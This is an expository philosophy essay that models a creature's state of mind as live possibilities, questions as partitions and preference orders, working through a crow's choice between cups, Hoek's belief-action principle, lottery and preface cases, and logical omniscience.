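# Modelling a Mind by Live Possibilities, Questions and Preferences

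## The three parts of the model

One common way to model a state of mind in philosophy and decision theory uses three objects from elementary set theory. The first is the set of ways the world might be that a creature has not ruled out. The second is a question, which divides those possibilities into rival answers. The third is an ordering of alternatives by preference. The model makes more precise the everyday practice of explaining what a creature does by what it believes and wants.

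Suppose a crow faces two upturned cups and lifts the left one. The ordinary explanation is that it believed there was food under the left cup and wanted food. The explanation needs both parts, because a full crow with the same belief might ignore the cups, and a hungry crow that believed the food was under the right cup would lift that one instead. Hoek observes in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* that explanations of human and animal behaviour, both ordinary and theoretical, also tend to assume that the creature's beliefs are coherent. This assumption is easy to miss, but a formal model at least makes it explicit, so we can ask how much of it is true.

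### Worlds, propositions, questions and rankings

A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, specific enough to settle every matter under discussion. In the crow example, there are two matters: whether the food is under the left cup or the right one, and whether the apparatus has a red lid or a blue one, which varies between trials. Together, these give four possible worlds.

| World | Food | Lid |
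|---|---|---|
| w₁ | left | red |
| w₂ | left | blue |
| w₃ | right | red |
| w₄ | right | blue |

A *proposition* is the set of worlds in which it is true. The proposition that the food is on the left is {w₁, w₂}, and the proposition that the lid is red is {w₁, w₃}. Logical relations then become relations between sets. The conjunction of these two propositions is their overlap, {w₁}. The negation of a proposition is the set of worlds it leaves out. One proposition entails another when every world in the first is also in the second.

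The *live possibilities* are the worlds a creature has not ruled out. A crow that has seen nothing of the set-up has all four worlds as live possibilities. If it watched a keeper put the food under the left cup but never saw the lid, it has only w₁ and w₂. In this model, a creature believes a proposition when the proposition is true in all its live possibilities. So it also believes whatever follows from its beliefs, which is an idealisation.

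A *question* is a partition of the worlds into cells that do not overlap and together include every world. Each cell is one complete answer. Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, uses this definition and counts any set of cells as an answer, so a partial answer is a set of several cells. "Where is the food?" has the cells {w₁, w₂} and {w₃, w₄}, and "What colour is the lid?" has {w₁, w₃} and {w₂, w₄}. Asking both questions divides the worlds into four cells of one world each. A partition that splits the cells of another, as this one does, is a *refinement* of it.

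Cells can differ in size, and a small change in the question can change them a good deal. Charlow (2011), in *Practical Language*, a dissertation on the meaning of imperatives, contrasts raising two yes-or-no questions with raising one about their conjunction. In the crow's case, asking two separate questions, whether the food is on the left and whether the lid is red, gives four cells. Asking the single question of whether both are true gives only two, {w₁} and {w₂, w₃, w₄}, and someone who is told "no" still does not know where the food is.

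A *preference order* ranks alternatives by which ones the creature would choose over others. Authors differ on whether the alternatives are worlds or propositions. The order contains no numbers, so the crow's ranking of food above insects and insects above nothing doesn't imply that food is worth 10 to it.

The model represents a state of mind as a triple (L, Q, ≽), where L is the set of live possibilities, Q is a partition and ≽ is a preference order. A question is open for a creature when the creature's live possibilities fall into more than one cell of the partition. For the crow that watched the keeper, the question about the food is closed and the question about the lid is open.

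L already fixes what the creature believes, but Charlow's definitions give a reason to include Q as well. He calls a proposition live in a state if it is compatible with the information there, and salient if each cell lies wholly inside or wholly outside it. Suppose all four worlds are live for a crow whose only question is where the food is. The proposition that the food is on the left is both live and salient for it. The proposition that the lid is red is live but not salient, because it cuts through both cells. A second crow that also wondered about the lid could have ruled out exactly the same worlds, so L alone would not distinguish the two.

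### The crow's decision

The crow can lift the left cup, lift the right cup, or leave and look for insects. An outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how strongly the crow prefers it. The zero and unit of the scale are conventional, as on a thermometer. Suppose food has a utility of 10, insects 3 and nothing 0. Suppose also that the crow's *credence*, or degree of belief, is 0.6 that the food is on the left and 0.4 that it is on the right. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its utilities across the cells, weighted by the credence in each cell. Lifting the left cup has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

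| Option | Food left (credence 0.6) | Food right (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift left | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Lift right | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Leave for insects | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A crow that maximises expected utility lifts the left cup, but it need not multiply anything to do so. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) sets out one reply to the worry that agents may not do such calculations, which is that a decision model aims to represent an agent's choices mathematically, not to duplicate the process in the agent's head.

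The table is a decision matrix, the standard tool for laying out a choice. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces it with a similar case. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a rescuer can block one shaft or neither. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one wherever they are. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine for certain, so the safe option is best. In the crow's case as described, the safe option can't be best, because the insects are worth only 3 and at least one cup has an expected utility of 5 or more whatever the crow's credences.

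If the value of the insects is raised to 7, though, a crow with credence 0.6 in the left cup should leave the cups alone. It still ranks food first, insects second and nothing last. So a ranking of the three outcomes alone does not determine what the crow should do under uncertainty. Neither does the set of live possibilities, which contains all four worlds whether the credence in "left" is 0.6 or 0.9. The triple as it stands does not include numerical credences or values. One can add them by hand, as here, or derive them from a much richer preference order that also ranks gambles.

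Hoek points out that the column headings of any such table form a partition of the possible worlds, and hence a question. In an example he takes from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, someone has to choose a wine for a dinner party. The columns are chicken, beef and herring, so the question is what is for dinner. Hoek notes that every major formal treatment of decision theory relies on partitions of this kind, although decision theorists have not typically thought of them as questions.

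His definition makes the link exact. An option is a function that assigns each possible world a utility, which is the value to the agent of what would have happened in that world had the agent taken the option. A choice raises a question when every option has a constant utility within each cell of that question. "Where is the food?" meets this condition, but "What colour is the lid?" does not, because the cell for red contains w₁, where lifting left is worth 10, and w₃, where it is worth 0. The four-cell question that combines the two also meets the condition, but its extra columns only repeat existing entries. The expected utilities are the same however the crow's credence of 0.6 is divided between w₁ and w₂.

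The four worlds in the example specify where the food is and what colour the lid is, but not what the crow does. The crow's preferences are about what it ends up with, which depends partly on what it does, so Hoek's functions assign an outcome to each pair of an option and a world. Alternatively, the worlds could specify the crow's act too, which would make twelve worlds, and the crow's preferences could rank them directly. The four in which it gets the food would rank highest, followed by the four in which it gets insects and then the four in which it lifts the wrong cup. Both approaches give the same result in the calculation above.

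### Where the parts come from

The idea that belief is connected to action owes most to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who wrote about it in 1926 and 1927. Hoek credits him with the principle that people are generally disposed to act on what they believe. Ramsey wanted to measure belief by its effects on choice, and he treated belief as a matter of degree.

Worlds came later, in the early 1960s, when the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka analysed belief in terms of the worlds compatible with what someone believes. Robert Stalnaker, an American philosopher, based a general account of belief, and also of conversation, on sets of worlds. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal call the set of worlds the classical picture of a belief state. The treatment of questions has a separate origin in the study of language.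 Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher, proposed in 1958 that a question introduces a set of alternative propositions, its possible answers. In the 1980s the Dutch semanticists Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed the version in which those answers form a partition.

Decision theory had meanwhile joined belief to preference. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* represents its idealised agent by a credence function and a utility function over the same space of propositions. Sharing the space is important because it lets the crow's opinion about the left cup and its interest in that cup concern the same thing. No structure yet included questions as a separate part.

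That came from a puzzle about grammar in linguistics. Starr's *Mood, Force and Truth* begins with three sentences: "Maya is singing", "Is Maya singing?" and "Maya, sing!" They clearly have something in common but differ in meaning. Starr proposes that the first adds information to what the speakers take for granted, the second raises an issue and the third introduces a preference. Murray and Starr (2020), in *The structure of communicative acts*, develop the idea across languages, matching three sentence types to three kinds of update. Stating the idea precisely requires an object that can represent information, issues and preferences together.

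These models combine the parts in different ways. In one version that Charlow develops, a single partition represents both the information and the open issues. Assertions trim every cell, questions split every cell, and separate preferences rank the worlds. *A preference semantics for imperatives* (Starr 2020) instead uses pairs of propositions, the first preferred to the second. If one keeper tells another to lift the left cup, the order adds a pair that ranks the live worlds in which he lifts it above those in which he does not. Starr also includes a trivial preference for the whole set of live worlds over the empty set, so one relation can represent both information and preference. *Explicit Indirection*, by Lepore and Stone, uses a streamlined version of Starr's system in which the ranked propositions are also the possible answers to the open questions.

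### From a conversation to one creature

These theories all describe conversations, and the states in them are mostly shared. Starr holds that speech acts directly affect only what the speakers mutually assume, not their private commitments. Lepore and Stone go further, holding that the record of a conversation is public and that the conventions of the language determine what goes on it, sometimes against the speaker's intention. A person can put a proposition on the record without believing it, or establish a preference she does not have by making a polite offer that everyone recognises as insincere. Charlow's view is closer to psychology, since he takes imperatives to express states of mind and to invite hearers to adopt corresponding ones.

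Using the same structure for the private state of one crow is therefore a further step that needs its own defence. Mathematically, a set, a partition and an ordering can describe one animal as readily as the shared assumptions of two people. Lepore and Stone remark that Starr's formalism can also characterise an individual's private take on a conversation, but that use still concerns a conversation.

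It is harder to find evidence of which question a crow has. A keeper can ask another keeper which cup the food is under, but a crow can't, so an observer needs some other evidence. Hoek's definition identifies a question without language, from the choice the crow faces. If the value of each option depends only on where the food is, then the choice raises the question of where the food is. The crow needs to answer that question, but it may not divide the possibilities that way. A crow that sorted its trials only by the colour of the lid would face the same choice, but its partition would not help it choose.

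## Belief as a set of live possibilities

A creature believes a proposition p when p is true in all its live worlds, or in symbols, when L ⊆ p. A creature with fewer live worlds therefore believes more. The crow that watched the keeper believes that the food is on the left, but it has no belief about the lid's colour, because the lid is red in one of its live worlds and blue in the other.

Some strong conclusions follow. If L contains at least one world, everything the creature believes is true in that world, so its beliefs are consistent. If the creature believes p and believes q, every live world is both a p-world and a q-world, so it also believes their conjunction. If p entails q, every p-world is a q-world, so a creature that believes p also believes q. If L were empty, the creature would believe every proposition, including contradictions, because there would be no live world in which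 any of them was false.

A set of live worlds can also be recovered from a list of beliefs, provided the beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction and entailment. Assuming for simplicity that there are finitely many worlds, the worlds in which all the beliefs are true form a non-empty set, and the creature believes exactly the propositions that this set entails. So a list of such beliefs and a set of live worlds carry the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls this combination of consistency and closure *deductive cogency*. It means that the agent has a single strongest belief, which entails all the others. The crow's strongest belief is {w₁, w₂}.

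### The classical belief-action principle

Hoek argues that closure is more than a side effect of a convenient definition, because it follows from a widely accepted view of how beliefs guide action. This would make it hard for a more realistic theory to drop closure and let creatures believe some things without believing what follows from them.

On Ramsey's view, someone who believes p has a general disposition to act on p. Hoek uses dominance to make "acting on p" precise. One option *p-dominates* another if it has a higher utility in every world where p is true. According to the *classical belief-action principle*, a creature that believes p is disposed to avoid p-dominated options in every decision it faces.

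Suppose the crow believes the food is on the left. In w₁ and w₂, lifting the left cup is worth 10, leaving for insects is worth 3 and lifting the right cup is worth 0. Lifting left dominates the other two options, so the crow will lift the left cup. If all four worlds are live, no option is better than another in all of them, so the principle gives no prediction.

Importantly, "every decision" includes composite ones, in which the creature makes several choices and we evaluate them together by adding their utilities.

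### Hoek's proofs

To prove the entailment case, suppose the crow believes p, and p entails q. Let b be any option that some alternative a q-dominates, meaning that a is better than b in every q-world. Every p-world is a q-world, so a is also better than b in every p-world. Believing p is therefore enough to make the crow avoid b. This holds for every q-dominated option, so the crow behaves in every decision as though it believed q.

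The proof for conjunction uses a bet. Let p be "the food is on the left" and q be "the lid is red", and suppose the crow believes both. p and q are true together only in w₁. The keeper now adds a lever that delivers a nut worth 10 if the food is on the left and the lid is red, and nothing otherwise. The crow can pull the lever or take insects worth 3. In w₁ the lever is better, so a crow that acted on the conjunction would pull it. Neither belief alone settles the choice, because the insects are better in w₂, where p is true, and in w₃, where q is true.

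Suppose the crow takes the insects anyway. The keeper then offers it a bet that gains 1 if the food is on the left and loses 4 if it is on the right.

| Choice | w₁ (left, red) | w₂ (left, blue) | w₃ (right, red) | w₄ (right, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the insects | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accept the bet | 1 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Refuse the bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
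| Insects and bet | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Lever and no bet | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the crow takes the insects and refuses the bet, its choice is p-dominated, because accepting is better in both worlds where the food is on the left. If it takes the insects and accepts the bet, the combination is q-dominated, because pulling the lever without betting is better in both worlds where the lid is red (10 against 4, and 0 against −1). Taking the insects therefore forces the crow to act against one of its two beliefs, so a crow that always acts on both will pull the lever, as if it believed the conjunction.

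The same construction works for any two beliefs and any pair of options. The prize must be smaller than the smallest margin by which the better option wins where both beliefs are true (7 here). The loss must be larger than the largest margin by which the other option wins where q is true (3 here). Suitable numbers always exist when there are finitely many worlds.

This proof depends on composite choices. Taking the insects and accepting the bet are each permissible for the crow on their own, and only the pair is dominated. A critic could object that a creature might apply its beliefs to each choice without evaluating the choices together. Hoek includes composite choices so that the principle covers cases in which someone acts on several beliefs jointly. This seems reasonable, since all but the shortest plans involve several choices, but it is an extra assumption about how beliefs guide action.

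The last proof shows that a creature that obeys the principle can't have inconsistent beliefs. If it did, then by repeated use of the betting argument it would have to act on the conjunction of those beliefs, which is true in no world. Every option would then dominate every other. Since there are no worlds where the conjunction holds, it is trivially true that lifting left is better than lifting right in all of them, and also that lifting right is better than lifting left. Whatever the crow did would be dominated, so no creature could have the disposition that the principle requires.

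These proofs show only that an agent behaves as if it believed q. To conclude that it does believe q, Hoek adds the Quacks-Like-a-Duck Principle: if an agent has the dispositions that go with a belief, and has them because of its other beliefs, then it has that belief too. Someone who thinks of beliefs as sentences stored in the head could reject this principle and insist that a creature has stored p but not q. But if they keep the classical belief-action principle, they still have to predict that the creature acts on q and that it never has inconsistent beliefs. People often fail to act on what follows from their beliefs, so weakening closure in the theory of mental states doesn't solve the problem unless the link between belief and action changes too.

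### Adding credences to the set

A set of worlds leaves out how likely each world is, as the crow's decision between the cups and the insects showed. This matters whenever no option dominates the others, which is usually the case for a creature that is unsure.

The standard remedy is to add a probability function, which gives each live world a number that is at least 0, with the numbers adding up to 1. The credence in a proposition is the sum of the numbers for the worlds in it. If w₁ and w₂ each have 0.3 and w₃ and w₄ each have 0.2, the crow's credence that the food is on the left is 0.6, as in the original example.

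The model now has two ways to represent belief, live worlds and credences. If every live world has positive probability and no other world has any, then a proposition has credence 1 exactly when it contains all the live worlds, so believing it is the same as being certain of it. This is one of the two main views about how full belief relates to credence. The other is that full belief is credence above some threshold short of 1, such as 0.99. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Richard Foley in calling this the *Lockean thesis*, after similar remarks by John Locke.

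For a creature that maximises expected utility, only certainty fits the classical belief-action principle. Suppose the crow's credence that the food is on the left is 0.99, and someone offers it a bet that gains 1 if this is true and loses 200 if it is false. Accepting is better than refusing in every world where the food is on the left, so a classical believer accepts. But the expected utility of accepting is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so a crow that maximises expected utility refuses. The same conflict arises at any credence below 1 if the possible loss is large enough, but it can't arise at credence 1.

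### The lottery

The lottery case, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961, is the best-known test of the two views. In this case, a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. For each ticket, your credence that it will lose is 0.99.

With a threshold of 0.99, you believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 100. You also believe that one of them will win. These beliefs can't all be true in the same world, so no non-empty set of live worlds can represent them. A higher threshold has the same problem with a bigger lottery, such as one with 1,000 tickets for a threshold of 0.999.

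A probability threshold for belief preserves some coherence. Whatever p entails is at least as probable as p, so belief remains closed under entailment from a single premise. If the threshold is above one half, you never believe both p and its negation. But you can believe two propositions without believing their conjunction, and a large collection of your beliefs can be inconsistent. Kyburg thought we should therefore give up closure under conjunction. Hoek's betting argument gives no reason to disagree with him, because someone who believes at 0.99 and refuses very risky bets does not satisfy its premise.

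If belief is certainty, the problem does not arise. There are 100 live worlds, one for each ticket that could win. You believe that some ticket will win, because that is true in all of them, but you do not believe that ticket 1 will lose, because it wins in one of them. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, describes this as one of the main attractions of the view, although she rejects the view. It fits the common intuition that you can fail to believe your ticket will lose, however large the lottery. She adds that 1 is the only threshold that isn't arbitrary, because it marks the difference between having some doubt and having none.

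The drawback is that we turn out to believe very little. Keefe is confident that Bern is in Switzerland and even more confident that London is in England, and we would ordinarily say she believes both. But she can imagine a far-fetched conspiracy in which London was not in England. If that is enough to bring her credence below 1, she doesn't believe even that London is in England.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three objections by the philosopher Jonathan Roorda to treating full belief as credence 1. Roorda fully believes that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth American president, and fully believes that Fillmore either was or was not a president, but he is more confident of the second. That difference would be irrational if both beliefs were certainties. Credence 1 would also commit him to accepting a bet that pays a dollar if Fillmore was the thirteenth president and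 costs a million if he was not. Finally, someone who updates by conditionalisation, replacing their old credences with those credences conditional on what they have learned, can never lower a credence of 1, so no evidence they had thought possible could weaken their full beliefs.

The preface case makes the drawback of the certainty view easier to see. An author has researched every statement in her book and believes each of them, but she admits in the preface that at least one is probably wrong. Keefe explains that a threshold below 1 again produces inconsistent beliefs, while the certainty view avoids them by implying that the author doesn't believe most of what she wrote. It seems right to say that you don't believe your lottery ticket will lose, but much less plausible to say that a careful author doesn't believe most of her own book.

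Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory tries to keep deductive cogency without requiring certainty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a rational agent believes a proposition only if her credence in it would stay above one half on learning anything she doesn't already disbelieve. This rules out believing that ticket 1 in the lottery will lose while thinking that another ticket, say ticket 2, might win. If she learned that the winner was one of those two, her credence that ticket 1 would lose would fall to one half. The beliefs that meet this condition form a consistent, deductively closed set, and the strongest of them can have a credence below 1.

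This compromise is attractive but has odd results. If we describe the same lottery with only two possibilities, "ticket 1 wins" and "some other ticket wins", the agent can believe that ticket 1 will lose. Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin give a case in which the theory leaves a doctor with almost no beliefs. Her credence that a patient will survive exactly n months is 1/2ⁿ, so she is more than 99.9 per cent confident that he will die within the year. But for any month she might set as the upper limit on his survival, learning that he had lived until then would make her credence that he won't live past it exactly one half. Leitgeb's condition requires a credence above one half, so she can't believe that he will die within the year, or within any other period.

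### What makes a possibility live

The views about certainty differ partly because "not ruled out" can mean different things. A world might be live because the creature's evidence is compatible with it. The crow saw the keeper put food under the left cup, but the keeper could have moved it without the crow noticing. On a strict reading of the evidence, worlds with the food on the right are still live, so the crow doesn't believe that the food is on the left. The same reasoning would rule out nearly every ordinary belief.

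Alternatively, a world might be live because the creature has not set it aside for the decision it is making. Weatherson (2024) develops a view of this kind in *Belief*. He describes a baseball fan, Sully, who knows that the Boston Red Sox won the World Series in 2004. Sully can choose between two free bets. One pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year, and the other pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins this year. He considers only two possibilities, that the Red Sox win this year and that they don't, and in both of them the Red Sox won in 2004. The $60 bet pays more if they win, and neither bet pays if they don't, so he takes the $60 bet. Unlike Sully, his friend Mack doesn't take the date as given. He wonders whether the year might have been 2005, decides that 2004 is very likely, and takes the same bet.

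On this account, the live possibilities are the columns of the agent's decision table. Hoek's columns cover every world, whereas Sully's cover only the worlds he has not set aside. The two are consistent if we treat Sully's columns as the parts of a full partition that overlap with L. *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* (Kim 2012) suggests a limit on what people can set aside, because the goal of deliberation determines which possibilities are relevant.

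Weatherson uses this idea to separate ordinary beliefs from beliefs about lotteries. Someone may be equally confident that the Florida Marlins won the 2003 World Series and that a certain lottery ticket will lose. They would use the first as a premise, for instance when counting how many titles the National League won that decade, but not the second, so they believe only the first. A credence threshold could not distinguish the two, because the credences are equal. Weatherson requires more for belief than being willing to take a proposition as given in some possible decision. The person must also be disposed to answer any question they are currently interested in the same way whether or not they are told to assume the proposition.

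The second condition means that a belief can disappear when the stakes rise. Suppose Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, and someone offers her a bet in which she wins a penny if this is true and loses her life if it is not. She sensibly refuses. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, who devised the example, say that she still believes it but that the danger overrides her usual disposition to rely on it. They think a rational person shouldn't lose a belief just because the stakes change, without new evidence. Weatherson replies that if she still believes it, she should conclude that she will win the penny and lose nothing. She wants the penny, so refusing would make no sense. He admits that losing the belief is unintuitive, but he thinks it is worse to say that she keeps it.

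Roger Clarke's *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) applies the same idea to credences. He argues that belief is credence 1 and that credences depend on context. A possibility we set aside doesn't reduce our credence at all, so we can be certain of many ordinary things in one context and not in another. This would answer the objection that certainty is too rare for belief to require it. Keefe doubts this. A person whose life comes to depend on whether a bank opens on Saturday may hesitate to say that it does, but her credence has arguably stayed the same, because she has learned nothing new about the bank.

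Keefe also distinguishes two senses of leaving a possibility open. The content of a belief can be compatible with the possibility, or the creature can give it some credence. The content of the crow's belief that the food is on the left rules out w₃ and w₄, where the food is on the right. But the crow may still give those worlds some credence, just as a mapmaker can draw a town on a map without being certain where it is. So L could represent the content of what a creature believes while some of its credence falls outside L. A probability function confined to L would then leave out part of the creature's uncertainty.

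The choice also affects whether Hoek's proofs apply, because Hoek assumes that a belief guides every decision. If L depends on the decision, offering the crow a bet on where the food is can bring w₃ and w₄ back into consideration, and the crow may refuse the bet without acting against anything it still believes. Its beliefs are closed and consistent within any one decision, because a single non-empty set represents them, but its beliefs in two different decisions need not be consistent with each other.

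## Questions as partitions of the possibilities

Two creatures with the same live possibilities can differ in how they can use them. One may readily use a piece of information to answer one question but get stuck on another that the same information would settle. Several philosophers explain this by making belief depend on questions as well as on live possibilities. Their theories use a few relations between partitions, which the crow's four worlds can illustrate.

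### Answers, refinements and parts

"The food is on the left" is a complete answer to "Where is the food?", because it is one of that question's cells. It is only a partial answer to the four-cell question "Where is the food, and what colour is the lid?", because it leaves both w₁ and w₂ open. The answers to a question also include the trivial one, which contains all the cells, and the contradictory one, which contains none. A question with n cells therefore has 2ⁿ answers, so the food question has 4 and the four-cell question has 16.

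Some propositions answer one question and not another. Suppose the keeper puts the food on the left whenever the lid is red, and on the right whenever it is blue. The proposition that the food and the lid match in this way is {w₁, w₄}. It is a partial answer to the four-cell question, but it doesn't answer the food question or the lid question, because it contains some but not all of the worlds in each of their cells.

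To form the *conjunction* of two questions, we take every overlap between a cell of one and a cell of the other, and discard the empty ones. The conjunction of the food question and the lid question is the four-cell question. The numbers of cells don't always multiply, though. The question of whether the food is on the left and the lid is red has the cells {w₁} and {w₂, w₃, w₄}. Its conjunction with the food question has only three cells, {w₁}, {w₂} and {w₃, w₄}, because {w₁} does not overlap with {w₃, w₄}.

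One question is *part* of another if every complete answer to the larger question determines a complete answer to the smaller one. In Hoek's example, "What month is it?" is part of "What date is it?" The larger question refines each of its parts. The food question is part of the four-cell question but not of the lid question. There are 15 ways to partition four worlds, and all 15 are parts of the four-cell question, so a complete answer to it settles every other question about these worlds.

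### Belief at a limited resolution

In 2018 the philosopher Seth Yalcin proposed that a belief state divides the possible worlds only as finely as the believer distinguishes them. Mandelkern's 2026 handout on questions and belief, *Mind & Language*, sets out the proposal formally. Relative to a question, a person's belief state is a set of that question's cells, and the person believes whatever is true throughout those cells. A proposition is *visible* relative to the question if it is one of the question's answers. Charlow calls this condition salience. Beliefs that are not visible stay in the background.

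Suppose the crow has seen enough trials to rule out every world in which the food and the lid don't match. If it distinguishes all four worlds, its belief state contains two cells, {w₁} and {w₄}. When it sees a red lid, it can rule out w₄ and lift the left cup. If it draws only the distinction between left and right, it can't represent what it has seen. Each of its two cells contains one world it should rule out and one it should keep, so it has to keep both cells, and seeing a red lid doesn't help it choose a cup.

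On Yalcin's view, as Kipper and colleagues explain it, finer partitions take more resources, measured roughly by the number of yes-or-no propositions needed to construct them. This number is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells, rounded up to a whole number of bits. A partition with two cells takes 1 bit and one with four cells takes 2. Three cells also take 2 bits, because log₂ 3 is about 1.58. The crow that keeps track of the lid as well as the food therefore needs one extra bit. One bit is little, but the number of cells doubles with every independent yes-or-no matter, so 20 such matters give more than a million cells. Yalcin holds that we miss some consequences of our beliefs because we lack the resources to divide the possibilities finely enough to see them. Murillo Vargas (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, makes the related point that a computation that answers a question has to work only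 with the cells of that question, instead of with every possible world.

An example from Robert Stalnaker shows why the proposal is useful. An absent-minded detective believes that the butler committed the murder and has overlooked the chauffeur. If the butler acted alone, the detective's belief implies that the chauffeur is innocent, but it seems wrong to say he has an opinion about someone he has never considered. On Yalcin's account, his state of mind settles the question with the cells "butler" and "not the butler", but not the question with the cells "butler", "chauffeur" and "neither". He might become less sure about the butler if he considered the finer question.

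Mandelkern thinks Yalcin's framework is more flexible than these examples require. They all concern what a person is aware of, so it might be enough to say that someone has beliefs about a question only if they are aware of it. He does find one case that is harder for this simpler theory. In another of Stalnaker's examples, King William III believes that he will avoid war with France. The sentence "William believes he will avoid a nuclear war with France" seems plainly false to some people, but the simpler theory would make it neither true nor false. Yalcin can make it false by giving William a separate belief state for the question about nuclear war, in which he has not ruled out such a war.

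### The problem of logical omniscience

The detective and the king have never considered the relevant possibility, but a more general difficulty arises for people who have. A believer whose beliefs form a single set of live worlds is *logically omniscient*, which means that it believes everything that follows from what it believes. People clearly aren't logically omniscient. Hoek points out that a logically omniscient person would have no reason to buy a calculator and would know how to solve a Rubik's cube as soon as they saw it. Joe, for example, can believe that a box contains exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs without believing that it contains 156 eggs, because he hasn't done the multiplication.

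Hoek shows that if propositions are just sets of worlds, it is difficult to say that people believe only the obvious consequences of their beliefs. The step from a conjunction to one of its conjuncts is as obvious as any: if Jill believes that tigers and zebras are striped, she surely believes that tigers are striped. But suppose p entails q. Then "p" and "p and q" are true in exactly the same worlds, so they are the same proposition, and anyone who believes p already believes "p and q". If people believe the conjuncts of what they believe, they also believe q, even when it is not an obvious consequence of p.

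In Hoek's main example, based on one by Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, a sphinx pins a traveller called Tom to the ground and offers to make him rich if he can name an English word that ends in -MT. Tom thinks hard and gives up. That night he writes home, "I never dreamt that sphinxes were real!", and then notices that "dreamt" ends in -MT.

If Tom believed all along that "dreamt" ends in -MT, it is hard to explain why he didn't say so when he stood to become rich. But he spelled the word correctly a few hours later, having learned nothing about spelling in between, which is hard to explain if he didn't believe it. Tom's case is ordinary. Psychologists often use word completion as a memory test, and Hoek notes that the difference between spelling a word and finding it from a few of its letters is extremely well documented.

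A second example comes from an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described in 2002. They asked one group of University of Arizona students to estimate how many murders there were a year in Detroit, and another group to estimate the number in Michigan. The median estimate was 200 for Detroit and 100 for Michigan, although Detroit is in Michigan. This suggests that many of the students asked about Michigan failed to use what they knew about Detroit. It doesn't show that any one student had conflicting beliefs, because the estimates came from different people.

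Hoek turns this into a story about one person, Mandy, a criminology student from Arizona. She guesses that Michigan had around 150 murders last year. When someone asks about Detroit, she says that she hadn't thought of it, that Detroit alone had over 200, and that the figure for Michigan must be much higher. She knew the Detroit figure from the start. If she had been logically omniscient, she would have ruled out every world in which Michigan had only 150 murders and would never have made her first guess.

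### Beliefs directed at questions

Hoek's solution is to pair the content of each belief with a question. A *question-directed proposition*, or quizposition, is an ordered pair ⟨Q, A⟩, where Q is a question and A is an answer to it. The pair is true in a world if that world is in one of the cells in A. Two such pairs can be true in the same worlds and still be different beliefs. For example, the crow's belief that the food is on the left could be directed at the food question, with the cell {w₁, w₂} as its answer, or at the four-cell question, with the cells {w₁} and {w₂} as its answer.

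Tom's case involves the spelling question, "How do you spell 'dreamt'?", and the sphinx's question, "Which English words end in -MT?" The cells of the spelling question are possible spellings of one word, while the cells of the sphinx's question are possible lists of words. "'Dreamt' ends in -MT" partially answers both questions. Tom believes this as an answer to the spelling question but not as an answer to the sphinx's question.

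Hoek connects such beliefs to action by revising the classical belief-action principle, under which believers act on their beliefs in every decision. Under the revised principle, someone who believes an answer to Q is disposed to act on that answer in decisions that raise Q. In these decisions, each option has a constant payoff within each cell of Q, and the believer is disposed to avoid any option that another dominates in the worlds where the answer is true.

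When Tom writes his letter, he chooses between strings of letters. Suppose a correct spelling is worth 1 to him and an incorrect one is worth 0. Here are a few of his options and a few possible spellings.

| Tom writes | Spelling is D-R-E-A-M-T | Spelling is D-R-E-A-M-E-D | Spelling is D-R-E-M-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-R-E-A-M-T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D-R-E-A-M-E-D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D-R-E-M-T | 0 | 0 | 1 |

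The payoffs depend only on how to spell "dreamt", so the decision raises the spelling question. Tom believes that the spelling is D-R-E-A-M-T. In the column where this is true, writing D-R-E-A-M-T is better than every other option, so the revised principle predicts that he will write it. (It wouldn't be enough for Tom to believe that the word ends in -MT, because D-R-E-M-T ends that way too.)

When Tom answers the sphinx, he chooses between replies. The columns now have to specify which words end in -MT, and some describe worlds in which English spelling is different.

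| Tom replies | Only "dreamt" ends in -MT | Only "unkempt" does | Only "unkempt" and "prompt" do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dreamt" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Prompt" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unkempt" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This decision doesn't raise the spelling question. In some of the worlds where "dreamt" is spelled D-R-E-A-M-T, "prompt" also ends in -MT, and in others it doesn't, so the reply "prompt" does not have a constant payoff within that cell. According to the revised principle, Tom's belief about the spelling of "dreamt" therefore has no bearing on what he does here. Since he has no answer to the question the decision does raise, he can admit defeat without acting against anything he believes.

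The classical principle can't allow for both acts. To explain the letter, we have to say that Tom believes the spelling is D-R-E-A-M-T. But in every world where that is true, replying "dreamt" to the sphinx is worth 1 and saying "I don't know" is worth 0, so a classical believer with this belief would never say "I don't know".

The revised principle also gives a plausible result for a case in between, where the sphinx asks Tom whether "dreamt" ends in -MT. His options would be "yes" and "no", and the value of each would depend only on the spelling of "dreamt". His belief would therefore guide his answer, and he would say yes. Mandy's first guess has the same explanation as Tom's silence. The value to her of a guess about Michigan depends on the number of murders there, so her belief about Detroit, which answers a different question, doesn't guide her guess.

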